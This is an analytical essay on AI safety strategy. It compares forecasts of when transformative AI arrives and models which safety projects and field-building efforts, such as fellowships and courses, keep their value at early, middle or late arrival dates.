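# AI safety work that keeps its value whenever transformative AI arrives

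## Arrival dates and what robust work means

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, above all by escaping human control. AI may at some point become powerful enough to transform the world, but nobody knows when. A safety project that produces results only after that point may come too late, while one rushed out for 2027 may be of little use if transformative AI arrives in 2045, with different leading companies and different technology. People in the field therefore look for work that keeps its value whenever that happens.

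### Terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation drastically. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, uses this threshold in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. His examples include an AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals nobody intended) and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose the threshold for planning, because most plans need to produce results before it is reached and later ones will probably be seriously disrupted.

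The threshold for transformative AI is blurry, because AI might double the pace of science years before it could seize control of anything, or the reverse. Ord compares such concepts to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers at the bottom can sensibly prepare to climb through it, even if they later disagree about whether they are inside it yet. A blurry threshold is probably good enough for deciding years ahead what to work on.

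The arrival date is when transformative AI appears. A project's payoff profile lists its value at each possible arrival date. With only three possible dates, the profile is v(2027), v(2035), v(2045), where v(t) is the project's value if transformative AI arrives in year t.

Projects could be scored out of ten for their value at an early, a middle and a late arrival date. A detailed plan for reducing risk with techniques that are ready to use today might score 8, 3 and 1. A programme that introduces high-school students to AI safety might score 0, 6 and 9. Both are specialised options, which do very well at some arrival dates and poorly at others. These scores are invented, but Forethought's researchers do think that detailed plans of this sort are most valuable if AI comes soon, and that student outreach is much less valuable if AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives later. A robust option,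 such as a project that scores 4, 5 and 5, keeps a worthwhile value at every arrival date considered, but need not be the best choice at any of them.

Applying that definition requires judging what counts as worthwhile and which arrival dates to consider. The choice of dates can determine whether work counts as robust. The school programme, for example, would qualify if 2027 were left off the list.

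### Three cases

Early arrival means transformative AI by the end of 2027, middle arrival by the end of 2035, and late arrival by the end of 2045. The dates come from Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note. It uses the three cases to compare leverage, which is how much a given effort can improve the outcome if arrival comes at a given date. That comparison required a picture of the world at each date.

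| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Very likely one of today's leading US companies | Probably the US, with a substantial chance of China; other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders | China and the US about equally likely |
| Speed of progress once AI does the research | Rapid, driven largely by better software | Probably slower than in the 2027 case | Probably slowest, perhaps with a long spell in which human-level AI workers are available |
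| Governments | Limited use of AI, no major US investment in safety research, no binding international agreement | About a decade of living with AI at today's level or above; probably better equipped to adopt newer systems | Longer still to notice the risk of an AI takeover and to fund work against it |
| The safety field | Fairly rich from investments in AI companies, but unable to spend most of its resources in time | More time to start organisations and train researchers | Some twenty more years of accumulated money and understanding, though perhaps few great ways to spend the money |

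Two arguments support the claim that a later arrival means slower progress afterwards. The first is that AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories, and Forethought's researchers expect the faster of these routes to be automated first. A later boom is then more likely to depend on chip production, which is slower because it requires physical construction. The second is that if each improvement is hard to get, transformative AI arrives late, and the improvements after its arrival are hard to get too.

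In the note's appendix, one of the two estimators put the chance that the US beats China to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) at 95% in the early case, 80% in the middle one and 50% in the late one. These are guesses, and the appendix presents them as such, but they suggest that in the late case, a project that works only through today's American companies has perhaps a 50% chance of being in the right country.

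Forethought dates its cases by fully automated AI research and development, the point at which AI can do all the work of building better AI, whereas Ord's threshold concerns effects on the world, or at least the power to cause them. Automated research could come first, by months if progress then accelerates sharply, or by years if limits on chips and factories slow it. Treating the two as one date is most accurate for the early case, where Forethought expects the fastest progress afterward, and least accurate for the late one.

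### How far apart the forecasts are

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, or from about 2029 to about 2126 counting from 2026, so he gives less than 10% to arrival by the end of 2027. He uses a demanding milestone, an AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is also doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He states no condition about how governments behave.

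Ord compares this with the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among people who expect AI soon. Kokotajlo's milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When Ord looked at the forecast, it put 28% on the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. The most likely year was 2028 and the median was 2030, but the 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord argues that even this famous advocate of short timelines was very unsure. Because informed people have disagreed for years, he thinks everyone should spread their probability widely. He adds that the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI arrives, so people should not wait for it to clear before planning.

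It is unclear whether Kokotajlo's numbers allow for governments slowing AI down. His group, the AI Futures Project, acknowledged in August 2026 that it had not been very clear about this in its forecasts. Since then it has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

Surveys and forecasting panels mostly give later dates, though the dates depend heavily on how the milestone is worded. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises the latest round, with answers from December 2024. The 1,580 respondents put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. The two questions sound almost the same to a layperson, but the answers are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts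 does not know why the gap is so large. It also suspects that researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which it drew its sample.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) in April and May 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, describes the panel's milestone as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. The experts' median was 2050. According to the Institute's June 2026 write-up, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, that figure assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought 80% likely. Including the remaining cases would make the median later. In its July 2026 question list, Metaculus, a public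 forecasting site, showed much earlier dates of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

These forecasts at least have definitions. Lee also discusses the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual industry review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report's last prediction for the coming year is simply "AGI 2027", which nobody can score because the report never defines AGI.

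### What changed in November 2026

All of these numbers predate METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, scores on Anthropic's own version of a standard capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

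The AI Futures Project responded within days. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was speeding progress up to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. (Progress was running at roughly 1.9 times the old rate, and four fifths of the 0.9 increase, the share attributed to AI, is about 0.7.) Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all of the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. That is close to the milestone in Forethought's early case. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar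 work, essentially the milestone behind Kokotajlo's figures by presidential term, will arrive before 2028.

Several others have moved the same way or already leaned that way. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds implies superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher, says in the lectures *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that he expects much faster capability gains within the next year or two.

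This large shift rests mainly on one report, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1x, which is very little, to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when the calculation includes other labs' models. The methods that Lifland and colleagues used also gave different results: their median dates for the superhuman researcher run from February 2027 to mid-2028, and the latest of these is already too late for the early case. Forecasts in this area also change quickly, so they could move back. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter.

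Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasters against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. This is a reason to move the panel's 2050 date somewhat earlier, but it doesn't refute that date, since someone can misjudge the recent pace and still be right that a long way remains.

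So the early case deserves far more weight than most forecasters gave it in the spring, but the late case is still plausible. The AI Futures forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, and one would make later dates more likely even if the forecasts are right about the technology.

### Thirteen months

When Forethought published its three cases in January 2026, the early arrival date was about twenty-three months away. Now, in December 2026, it is about thirteen months away. A project that needs eighteen months to produce its first useful result could have counted as robust at the start of the year. The same project started now would have no value if transformative AI arrived on the early date, unless partial results helped.

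The practical limit is shorter than thirteen months, because someone needs time to use the result. A method for detecting deception that appears in December 2027 comes too late to help with a system that a company trained and deployed that autumn. To pay off at any date, work must therefore now produce results within about a year. Few projects in any field do, and many of the things people call robust, such as a new institution or a generation of researchers, inherently take longer to develop.

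Being quick to finish doesn't make a project robust either. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He rejects plans that assume more time than that, and also plans that assume the crucial events will come in 2027 and have no fallback if they don't. A robust project has to avoid both faults, so it must be useful in thirteen months and still useful in nineteen years.

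## How the value of a project depends on the arrival date

Some safety projects could help within thirteen months, while others could not help before the 2030s. Most of the difference comes from features that people can estimate before they start. One is payoff lag, the time between a project's start and its first useful result. After that, the project's output may grow, and its older results may go out of date. Ord's July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* describes two more features. Serial depth is the number of steps that must be done in sequence, however many people work on them. Nearsightedness is the difficulty of seeing a distant problem clearly, which makes early work on it more likely to be misdirected.

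### Two invented projects

Suppose two projects start at the end of 2026. Project X, perhaps a team that tests current AI models for dangerous behaviour, produces nothing for half a year and then one unit of useful work a year. Each unit loses value at a continuous rate of 20% a year as the models it concerns go out of use. Project Y, perhaps a new graduate programme, produces nothing for five years. Its output then starts at one unit a year and grows at a continuous rate of 15% a year because graduates go on to teach others. All the numbers are made up for illustration.

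The value at arrival is then the sum of everything a project has produced by that date, with X's older work marked down for age. If arrival is n years away, the lag is L years and g is the yearly growth rate, the total is

v = (e^(g × (n − L)) − 1) / g

when n is greater than L, and zero otherwise. For Y, g is 0.15. For X it is −0.2, because a steady output that ages adds up to the same total as an output that shrinks. The three arrival dates correspond to n = 1, 9 and 19.

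| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 0.5 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Project Y | 0 | 5.5 | 47.8 |

X can never be worth more than 5, because at that level the value lost to ageing each year equals the value added by new work. It reaches most of that value by 2035 and gains only 0.8 over the next ten years. Y overtakes X around the start of 2035, so the two are nearly tied in the middle case. X would be well ahead if that case were set two years earlier.

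The comparison favors Y because it assumes that Y's work doesn't age. If Y's work aged as fast as X's, Y would score 3.9 in the middle case and 23.2 in the late one, so half of Y's value in the late case comes from this assumption.

### Lag and serial depth

A project that is delayed at the start loses its last stretch of output before arrival, which is the most productive one if the project is growing. If Y needed seven years instead of five to get going, its value would fall from 5.5 to 2.3 in the middle case and from 47.8 to 33.7 in the late one. For X, an extra half-year would hardly matter in the middle or late case, but would reduce its value to zero if AI arrived at the end of 2027.

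Money and staff can shorten some lags, but serial depth limits how far. For example, a research programme might have 60 person-years of work that can be divided among staff, followed by four one-year steps that each depend on the one before. Twenty people would finish in seven years and sixty people in five, but no number of people could finish in less than four. Ord compares this to building a skyscraper, where builders need the structure of one storey before they can start on the next.

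This is a reason to start deep research early, but Ord was less certain about it than about anything else in the essay. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, and starting earlier also raises the risk of working on the wrong problem.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled how a funder should spread spending over the years. Research might get cheaper as it accumulates, because problems break into pieces that many people can tackle at once, or more expensive, because progress comes to depend on a few problems that few people can solve. They didn't know which effect was stronger, so they assumed that the two cancel out. When they tried strong versions of each, the optimal spending was faster in both cases. They left it to later work to explain why this happened when research got more expensive.

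Automating research with AI might not remove the limit either. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* sketches how technology might grow once AI has automated research and development. In that sketch, soft limits on parallel work slow the explosive growth that would otherwise follow, and hard limits prevent it. The same limits would presumably apply to automated safety research, since a million copies of an AI researcher would still be working in parallel. Epoch AI also points out that AI could speed up research in other ways, for instance if each copy's judgement about what to investigate improves much faster than a person's. That could shorten the serial steps.

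### Compounding growth

Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and much of the money and staff in AI safety came from it. Forethought considers it "not implausible" that similar growth will continue for another ten to twenty years, which would multiply the community's starting size as follows:

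| Years until arrival | At 10% a year | At 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (end of 2027) | 1.1 times | 1.25 times |
| 9 (end of 2035) | 2.4 times | 7.5 times |
| 19 (end of 2045) | 6.1 times | 69 times |

A project's growth rate, which nobody can know in advance, barely affects its value if transformative AI arrives early. With a late arrival, the project is worth eleven times as much at the highest growth rate in the range as at the lowest.

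Growth of this kind also tends to level off. In Ord's account, an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later, but only until the people who are easiest to reach have joined. In Cook and Corlouer's model, money grows at 20% a year at first, and the rate falls over ten years to 8.5%, about the historical return of the US stock market. If the rate falls steadily, money grows about 9-fold in nineteen years, compared with 45-fold if the 20% had lasted. Over nine years the difference is much smaller, 3.8-fold compared with 6-fold.

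The effective altruism movement has grown unevenly. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences, courses and an online forum, counted 20–25% more people using its programmes in 2025, after two years of moderate decline. Some of that decline was probably deliberate, because CEA explicitly gave growth a low priority in 2024 while it cut its costs by a quarter. In 2025, attendance at virtual events more than doubled, while the number of people logging in to the forum rose by 1%. These figures cover the wider movement, and the AI safety field has its own growth record.

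A movement can lose money much faster than it loses people. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the movement's wealth had grown by 21% a year, from an assumed $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in mid-2022. About $17 billion of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They published on 24 October 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks later. Without his fortune, the same calculation gives growth of about 6 or 7% a year.

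Forethought acknowledges that over long periods a movement may fizzle out, drift in its values or lose its resources, and suggests adjusting the growth rate for these risks. This works for calculating an average, but the average can hide very different outcomes. Suppose a community grows by 15% a year and has a 5% chance each year of collapsing completely. After nineteen years its average size is 5.4 times the original, the same as with steady growth of about 9% a year. But there is a 38% chance that it is fourteen times as large and a 62% chance that it no longer exists. Anyone who relied on it as the robust part of their plan would probably be left with nothing from it if transformative AI arrived late.

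Drift is harder to notice than collapse, because membership can keep rising while the share of members doing useful work falls. Ord lists changed values and a greater risk of collapse among the dangers of growing too fast, and says people should weigh both against the benefits of growing sooner.

### Ageing of results

Safety research can lose its value when AI developers change how they build their systems, and political influence can lose its value when the people or companies one has influence over stop mattering. Cook and Corlouer needed annual rates for both losses, and Cook guessed them, in some cases after no more than five minutes' thought. He guessed that influence over AI development loses 25% of its value a year, which halves it every 2.8 years, and that research loses 3% a year.

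At those rates, 78% of today's influence would survive until the end of 2027, about 11% until the end of 2035 and less than 1% until the end of 2045. For research, the shares would be 97%, 76% and 57%. Cook was very unsure about the rate for research, and his 90% interval ran from 1% to 20% a year. He also guessed that only 1–30% of the research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. That implies a loss of roughly 4–16% a year, so research on one particular kind of system probably loses value much faster than his average for research.

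The 20% rate for Project X is at the top of Cook's range and suits work closely tied to current models. At a rate of 3%, X would score 0.5, 7.5 and 14.2, ahead of Y in both the early and middle cases. A project with a short lag and durable results would be nearly robust even without any growth. Such projects are hard to find because the quickest ones usually study current models.

### Nearsightedness and general-purpose resources

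The formula also assumes that every unit of work will be relevant. Ord imagined someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk was more important, that regulation would have helped more than technical work, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to solve her problem anyway. Later tools might also have made the same work much easier. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later, and equally plausible that early work on growth, or on choosing a better direction, could be worth ten times as much. He offered both figures as impressions and called for quantitative models.

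He advised spending the next decade mostly on working out what to do, improving skills and organisations, and growing the movement, and leaving most direct research for later decades. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, earns the subject academic respect, or gives a young movement something concrete to raise money with.

This advice depended on having a lot of time. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while a subgroup of leading AI researchers gave 2050. He therefore expected 25 to 35 years before most of the risk. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2027, there will have been only thirteen and a half years, and the decade of preparation took most of them. But he was right that the problem was hard to see. As he notes in *Broad Timelines*, the large language models at the centre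 of today's AI didn't exist nine years ago, so nobody in 2014 could have studied their particular weaknesses.

Ord's remedy for nearsightedness is to build general-purpose resources that people can redirect later, such as political influence, advocates for the cause, money and earning potential. If Project Y were a research agenda fixed in 2026, and only a tenth of its work turned out to be relevant in 2045, its late value would drop from 47.8 to 4.8, slightly below X's. If Y instead trained people who could switch to whatever problem mattered by then, it might keep most of the 47.8.

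A resource that is easy to redirect can still lose its value quickly, though. Influence is on Ord's list, and Cook expected it to age fastest. The two claims are compatible because Cook meant influence over AI developers, who may lose their lead, while a respected adviser to several governments might stay useful for longer. Cook also guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2% as much. Buying influence early therefore gets more for the money, but the influence is more likely to fade before it is needed.

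A general-purpose resource such as money also has to be turned into something specific before it helps, and that takes time. Cook and Corlouer modelled a "fire alarm", a warning that tells funders exactly when AGI will arrive. Without a warning, money still unspent when AGI arrives contributes nothing in this model. With a year's warning, in which funders manage to spend 20% of their money, their plan scored 56% higher on the model's measure of success than with no warning. With six months' warning and 10% of the money spent, it scored 36% higher.

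Models give different answers about how quickly to spend in the meantime. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the best rates for the 2020s were mostly between 5% and 35% of the funder's capital a year, and were highest when the median arrival date was 2030 and the safety problem was hard. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model, in which the best rate never exceeds 5% a year even if AGI is expected soon, but says that this model isn't correct. Money is probably the most flexible resource on Ord's list, yet the recommended spending rates can differ by a factor of seven.

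### Why output is only a proxy for value

The scores for X and Y count work done, whereas the value of a project is the difference it makes to the outcome. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015), a reply to Ord, models this difference. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred, the chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the total work done on it. The benefit of one extra unit of work is then inversely proportional to that total. If AI arrives early, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each unit of work adds more benefit.

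He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving in the fifty years after that ("later"). The relative value of soon-focused work is the product of three ratios:

- how likely soon is compared with later
- how well today's work fits the soon problem compared with the later one, which is where nearsightedness comes in
- how much total work the later problem will receive compared with the soon one.

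Median guesses from a handful of his colleagues for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying them gives an estimate that soon-focused work is about 3.3 times as valuable as work focused on later AI, even though the colleagues thought AI was far more likely to come later. This suggests doing more direct research early on, contrary to Ord's advice. The colleagues also seem to have thought nearsightedness was a milder problem than Ord did, since their guesses for the second ratio ran from 0.5 to 3, compared with his figure of a tenth. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the ratio compares two targets for today's work, while Ord's figure compares research now with research later.

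The answer changes if today's work attracts more work in future. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, a 1% increase in all the work done so far keeps the total 1% higher forever, and work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two models, and warned that swapping one person's guesses for another's could reverse the conclusion.

His "soon" ran until 2035, so it covers both the early and middle cases here. The probabilities have also changed a lot since 2015. Ord's current median of 2038 would make soon and later about equally likely, which raises the first ratio from 0.22 to roughly 1. With the other guesses unchanged, soon-focused work would come out ahead in both models, by factors of 15 and 3. Those guesses probably need revising too, given how much the field has developed since then, but only a big revision would cancel a factor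 of 15.

The same logic changes how the scores of X and Y compare across dates. Suppose the total amount of safety work in the world grows at a continuous 15% a year. By the end of 2045 it is 4.5 times as large as at the end of 2035, so each unit counts for 4.5 times less. At the end of 2027 it is 3.3 times smaller than in 2035, and each unit counts for 3.3 times more. In units of 2035 value, the scores become:

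| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project X, adjusted | 1.6 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Project Y, adjusted | 0 | 5.5 | 10.7 |

Y still beats X in the late case by the same factor, because the adjustment applies to both projects equally. But Y's late score is now only about twice its middle score, down from almost nine times. X now does worst in the late case, where its unadjusted score was highest. Anyone who averages over arrival dates would now give Y much less credit than they would have from the first table.

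A logarithm may not be the right curve either. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the chance of success is an S-shaped function of how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. A little work matters a great deal near the middle of the curve, but achieves almost nothing when preparation is far from sufficient or success is almost certain. X's half a unit in 2027 could be decisive or irrelevant, depending on what everyone else has done by then. Preparedness also combines research with influence. If the two are poor substitutes for each other, excellent research achieves little unless somebody can persuade AI developers to use it.

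### A five-year project and an uncertain date

The scores so far assume a known arrival date. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord considers an uncertain one, using the example of writing a book. A book needs about five years to have real impact, which covers planning, finding a publisher, writing, publication and at least another year to find readers. Ord once hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. He now considers it one of the best things he has done. After finishing it, he thought there was no time for another book, but he has since decided that he gave this concern too much weight. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a new book would keep about 80% of the expected value it would have with no deadline.

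The argument's arithmetic is correct, but the result depends entirely on the forecast. Kokotajlo's distribution from earlier this year, which had a median of 2030, gave about a 50% chance of arrival within five years. Under that forecast, a book would keep only half its value. His group's November update implies an even larger reduction.

Ord's 80% is also a little optimistic on his own numbers, because it counts the book's whole value as soon as the five years are over, while a book's influence usually comes gradually. Suppose that influence is spread evenly over the next ten years and the yearly chance of arrival is constant. With a 1 in 5 chance of arrival in the first five years, the book keeps about 65% of its value. With a 50% chance, it keeps about 27%.

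Even if the cut is large, whether to write the book depends on what else the author could do. Ord guesses that an option whose benefits are five to ten years away would still be a person's best choice about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times as good as the second best. To beat an alternative with immediate benefits, a book that keeps 80% of its value has to be more than 1.25 times as good before the cut, while one that keeps 27% has to be almost four times as good, and far fewer books would be.

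## Recruiting and training people

Field-building means increasing the number, skill or organisation of people working on AI safety. It is one of the main candidates for work that keeps its value whenever transformative AI arrives, because trained people can switch to new problems. The main doubt is whether recruits become useful soon enough.

### From first contact to useful work

People usually hear about AI safety from a friend, a book or a student group. They may then take a course, do a fellowship and look for a job. A course from BlueDot Impact, a large provider of free AI safety courses, takes about 25–30 hours, according to Longterm Wiki. Fellowships take longer. At MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a leading fellowship, people do research under an experienced mentor for 12 weeks and can then apply for another 6–12 months of funding.

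Finding work takes some more months. MATS followed up with the 36 people in its spring 2024 extension phase about five months after the programme. By then, 61% were working full time on AI safety and 22% were doing some safety-related work. All 36 had continued past the first 12 weeks, so an average fellow probably takes longer to find work. Counting the application period, someone who applies today might have a job in about a year.

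Many of a training programme's results appear only months after it ends. When MATS (2026) surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 36% of respondents from the two newest cohorts had published something since the programme, compared with 77% of those from earlier cohorts. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, says that its most important results, such as new organisations and field-defining research, typically appear 6–18 months after the programme ends.

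The time before someone's first programme varies most. Asya Bergal, who works on field-building at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, collected career stories for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, came across the AI safety community at 14 and started his first safety internship about seven years later, after university. Marius Hobbhahn received a book about superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015. He began safety research with a grant in 2022, did MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Max Nadeau went to a small retreat as a student in 2022. Someone there offered him a job teaching at a machine-learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. The job led to an internship and then a career.

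Bergal chose these stories herself, so they show what can happen but not the average. In the first two, though, most of the delay was ordinary education. People who already have the skills can skip it, which is why some routes into the field take much longer than others to produce results.

| Route | Time from first contact to useful work | Earliest case it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-career transfer | A few months to a year, much of it spent on finding a post | 2027 |
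| Fellowship | About a year from application | 2027, but only just |
| University group | Usually two to five years, sometimes less than one | Mostly 2035 |
| School outreach | Usually five to eight years | 2035 |
| Founding an organisation | One to two years before it reaches many people or produces much research | Mostly 2035 |

The ranges are rough estimates based on programme lengths and individual careers. The last range draws partly on 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which has seen several training projects grow from a pilot to hundreds of participants within a year or two.

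People in the field disagree about how well recruiting and training suit an early arrival of transformative AI. When a reader asked Bergal whether short timelines favour direct work, one person replied that they count against outreach to school students but not against much else. This person said that recruits often start doing useful work in less than a year, and that even some university students do. Another commenter had seen school students do the same.

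The more common view is that growing the community suits scenarios where transformative AI arrives at a middle or late date. Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, described a nineteen-year process in which a local group needs two years to develop good activities, takes two more to expand, and then runs for five, after which its members take five years to become capable researchers and do research for another five. Thomas Woodside replied that if AGI were five years away, recruiting undergraduates wouldn't matter at all, though he made an exception for approaching executives, policymakers and established researchers.

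The two sides are mostly measuring different things. Leong's nineteen years is the time a new group takes to have its full effect, and by his figures the first member becomes a capable researcher after about five. The claim about useful work within a year is about individuals, probably the quickest ones, in existing programmes. Someone who founds a student group today is counting on having until at least 2035, whereas an extra place on a fellowship starting next month could still help in 2027.

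### The multiplier argument

If you spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their career, instead of spending that time on direct work yourself, you almost double your lifetime impact. Bergal calls this the naive case for field-building and says it depends on how good your own direct work would have been and how easy it is to convince people as talented as you.

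The arrival date matters to both. Suppose someone gives up t years of direct work to recruit. This brings in k people who would never have come otherwise, who start work L years from now and whose work is worth q times the recruiter's own. If arrival is n years away and nobody leaves the field, recruiting is better when

k × q × (n − L) > t

Suppose a year of organising a student group produces, on average, half an extra researcher (k = 0.5), who is as good as the organiser (q = 1) and starts after two years. The organiser gives up one year of research, and the gain is nothing by the end of 2027, 3.5 years of research by the end of 2035 and 8.5 by the end of 2045. The organiser breaks even at the end of 2030. To break even by the end of 2027, the organiser would need four recruits who start after nine months.

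Few people recruit that well, but BlueDot might come close. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has a team of seven and has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, nearly 1,000 of whom now have full-time safety jobs. If the courses made each of those 1,000 only 10% more likely to join the field, they added nearly 100 careers, or about three per staff-year for seven people working five years. The 10% is 80,000 Hours' own illustrative figure, and both estimates depend on it.

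On the first premise, Bergal relies on intuition because she has no rigorous method for comparing direct work with field-building. She thinks many recent hires on research and policy teams could help found field-building organisations, and would achieve more by doing so. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told her he didn't know how many of them had the ability, but that those who did should strongly consider it. Bergal's team funds much of this field-building, so she has a stake in the answer. But in 2021 she split her time between technical and field-building grants, and she moved to field-building full time partly because it already seemed several times more impactful. She thinks the gap may have narrowed since, because technical work now has better opportunities.

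### The 2023 survey

For the second premise, Bergal relies on surveys that her team ran in 2020 and 2023. The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks, mostly AI, or seemed likely to. They included staff of AI companies and safety organisations as well as promising people early in their careers. In one question, the team asked them to list the four most important influences on their career path, without suggesting any.

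Of the 329 respondents in 2023, 60% listed a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's field-building team was funding. The most common answer was university groups (82 people, or 25%), followed by career advice from 80,000 Hours (20%), effective altruism conferences (12%) and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety (11%). Only 2% named MATS, and 2% named the online course that BlueDot grew out of.

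Bergal lists several limits of the survey. Her team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations. Respondents judged their own influences, and may have thought of Coefficient Giving's grantees because they knew who was asking. The answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now. MATS and the online course were new then, so their low figures are less informative.

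The team also surveyed only people who had joined the field or looked likely to, so the results don't measure how many students attend a group and then do something else. A quarter of respondents could have named university groups whether one member in ten stays in the field or one in a thousand. Someone who names a group as a major influence might also have joined the field without it. The survey is decent evidence that field-building programmes reach the people who end up in AI safety, but it barely helps estimate k.

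### What the programmes report

The data that talent programmes publish don't show whether the programmes work. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation expert new to AI safety, audited seventeen of them for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave its full cost per outcome.

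MATS says that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. The 2025 alumni survey gives higher rates, between 83% and 100% depending on the cohort, though the accompanying text gives 50–80% or more. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound. The true rate is probably between the 61% measured after five months and 80%.

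It is much harder to say how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. In the programme's 2024 analysis, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, but that figure combines two very different answers. MATS also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks such motivated people are the most likely to have entered the field regardless. That seems right as far as motivation goes, but being motivated doesn't get someone a mentor, and most alumni weren't willing to take part unpaid.

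Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get people into safety careers as fast as possible, and doesn't aim to be the deciding factor in every hire. In the 2024 data, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing how many applicants just above and just below a programme's cutoff score work full time on AI safety eighteen months later. The two groups are probably about equally promising, so the difference would show roughly what the programme added. The test would be cheap, and much of the information is already public on professional networking sites. Most cohorts are too small for this, so several programmes would have to pool their data. The test would also provide little evidence about the strongest applicants, who may account for much of a programme's value.

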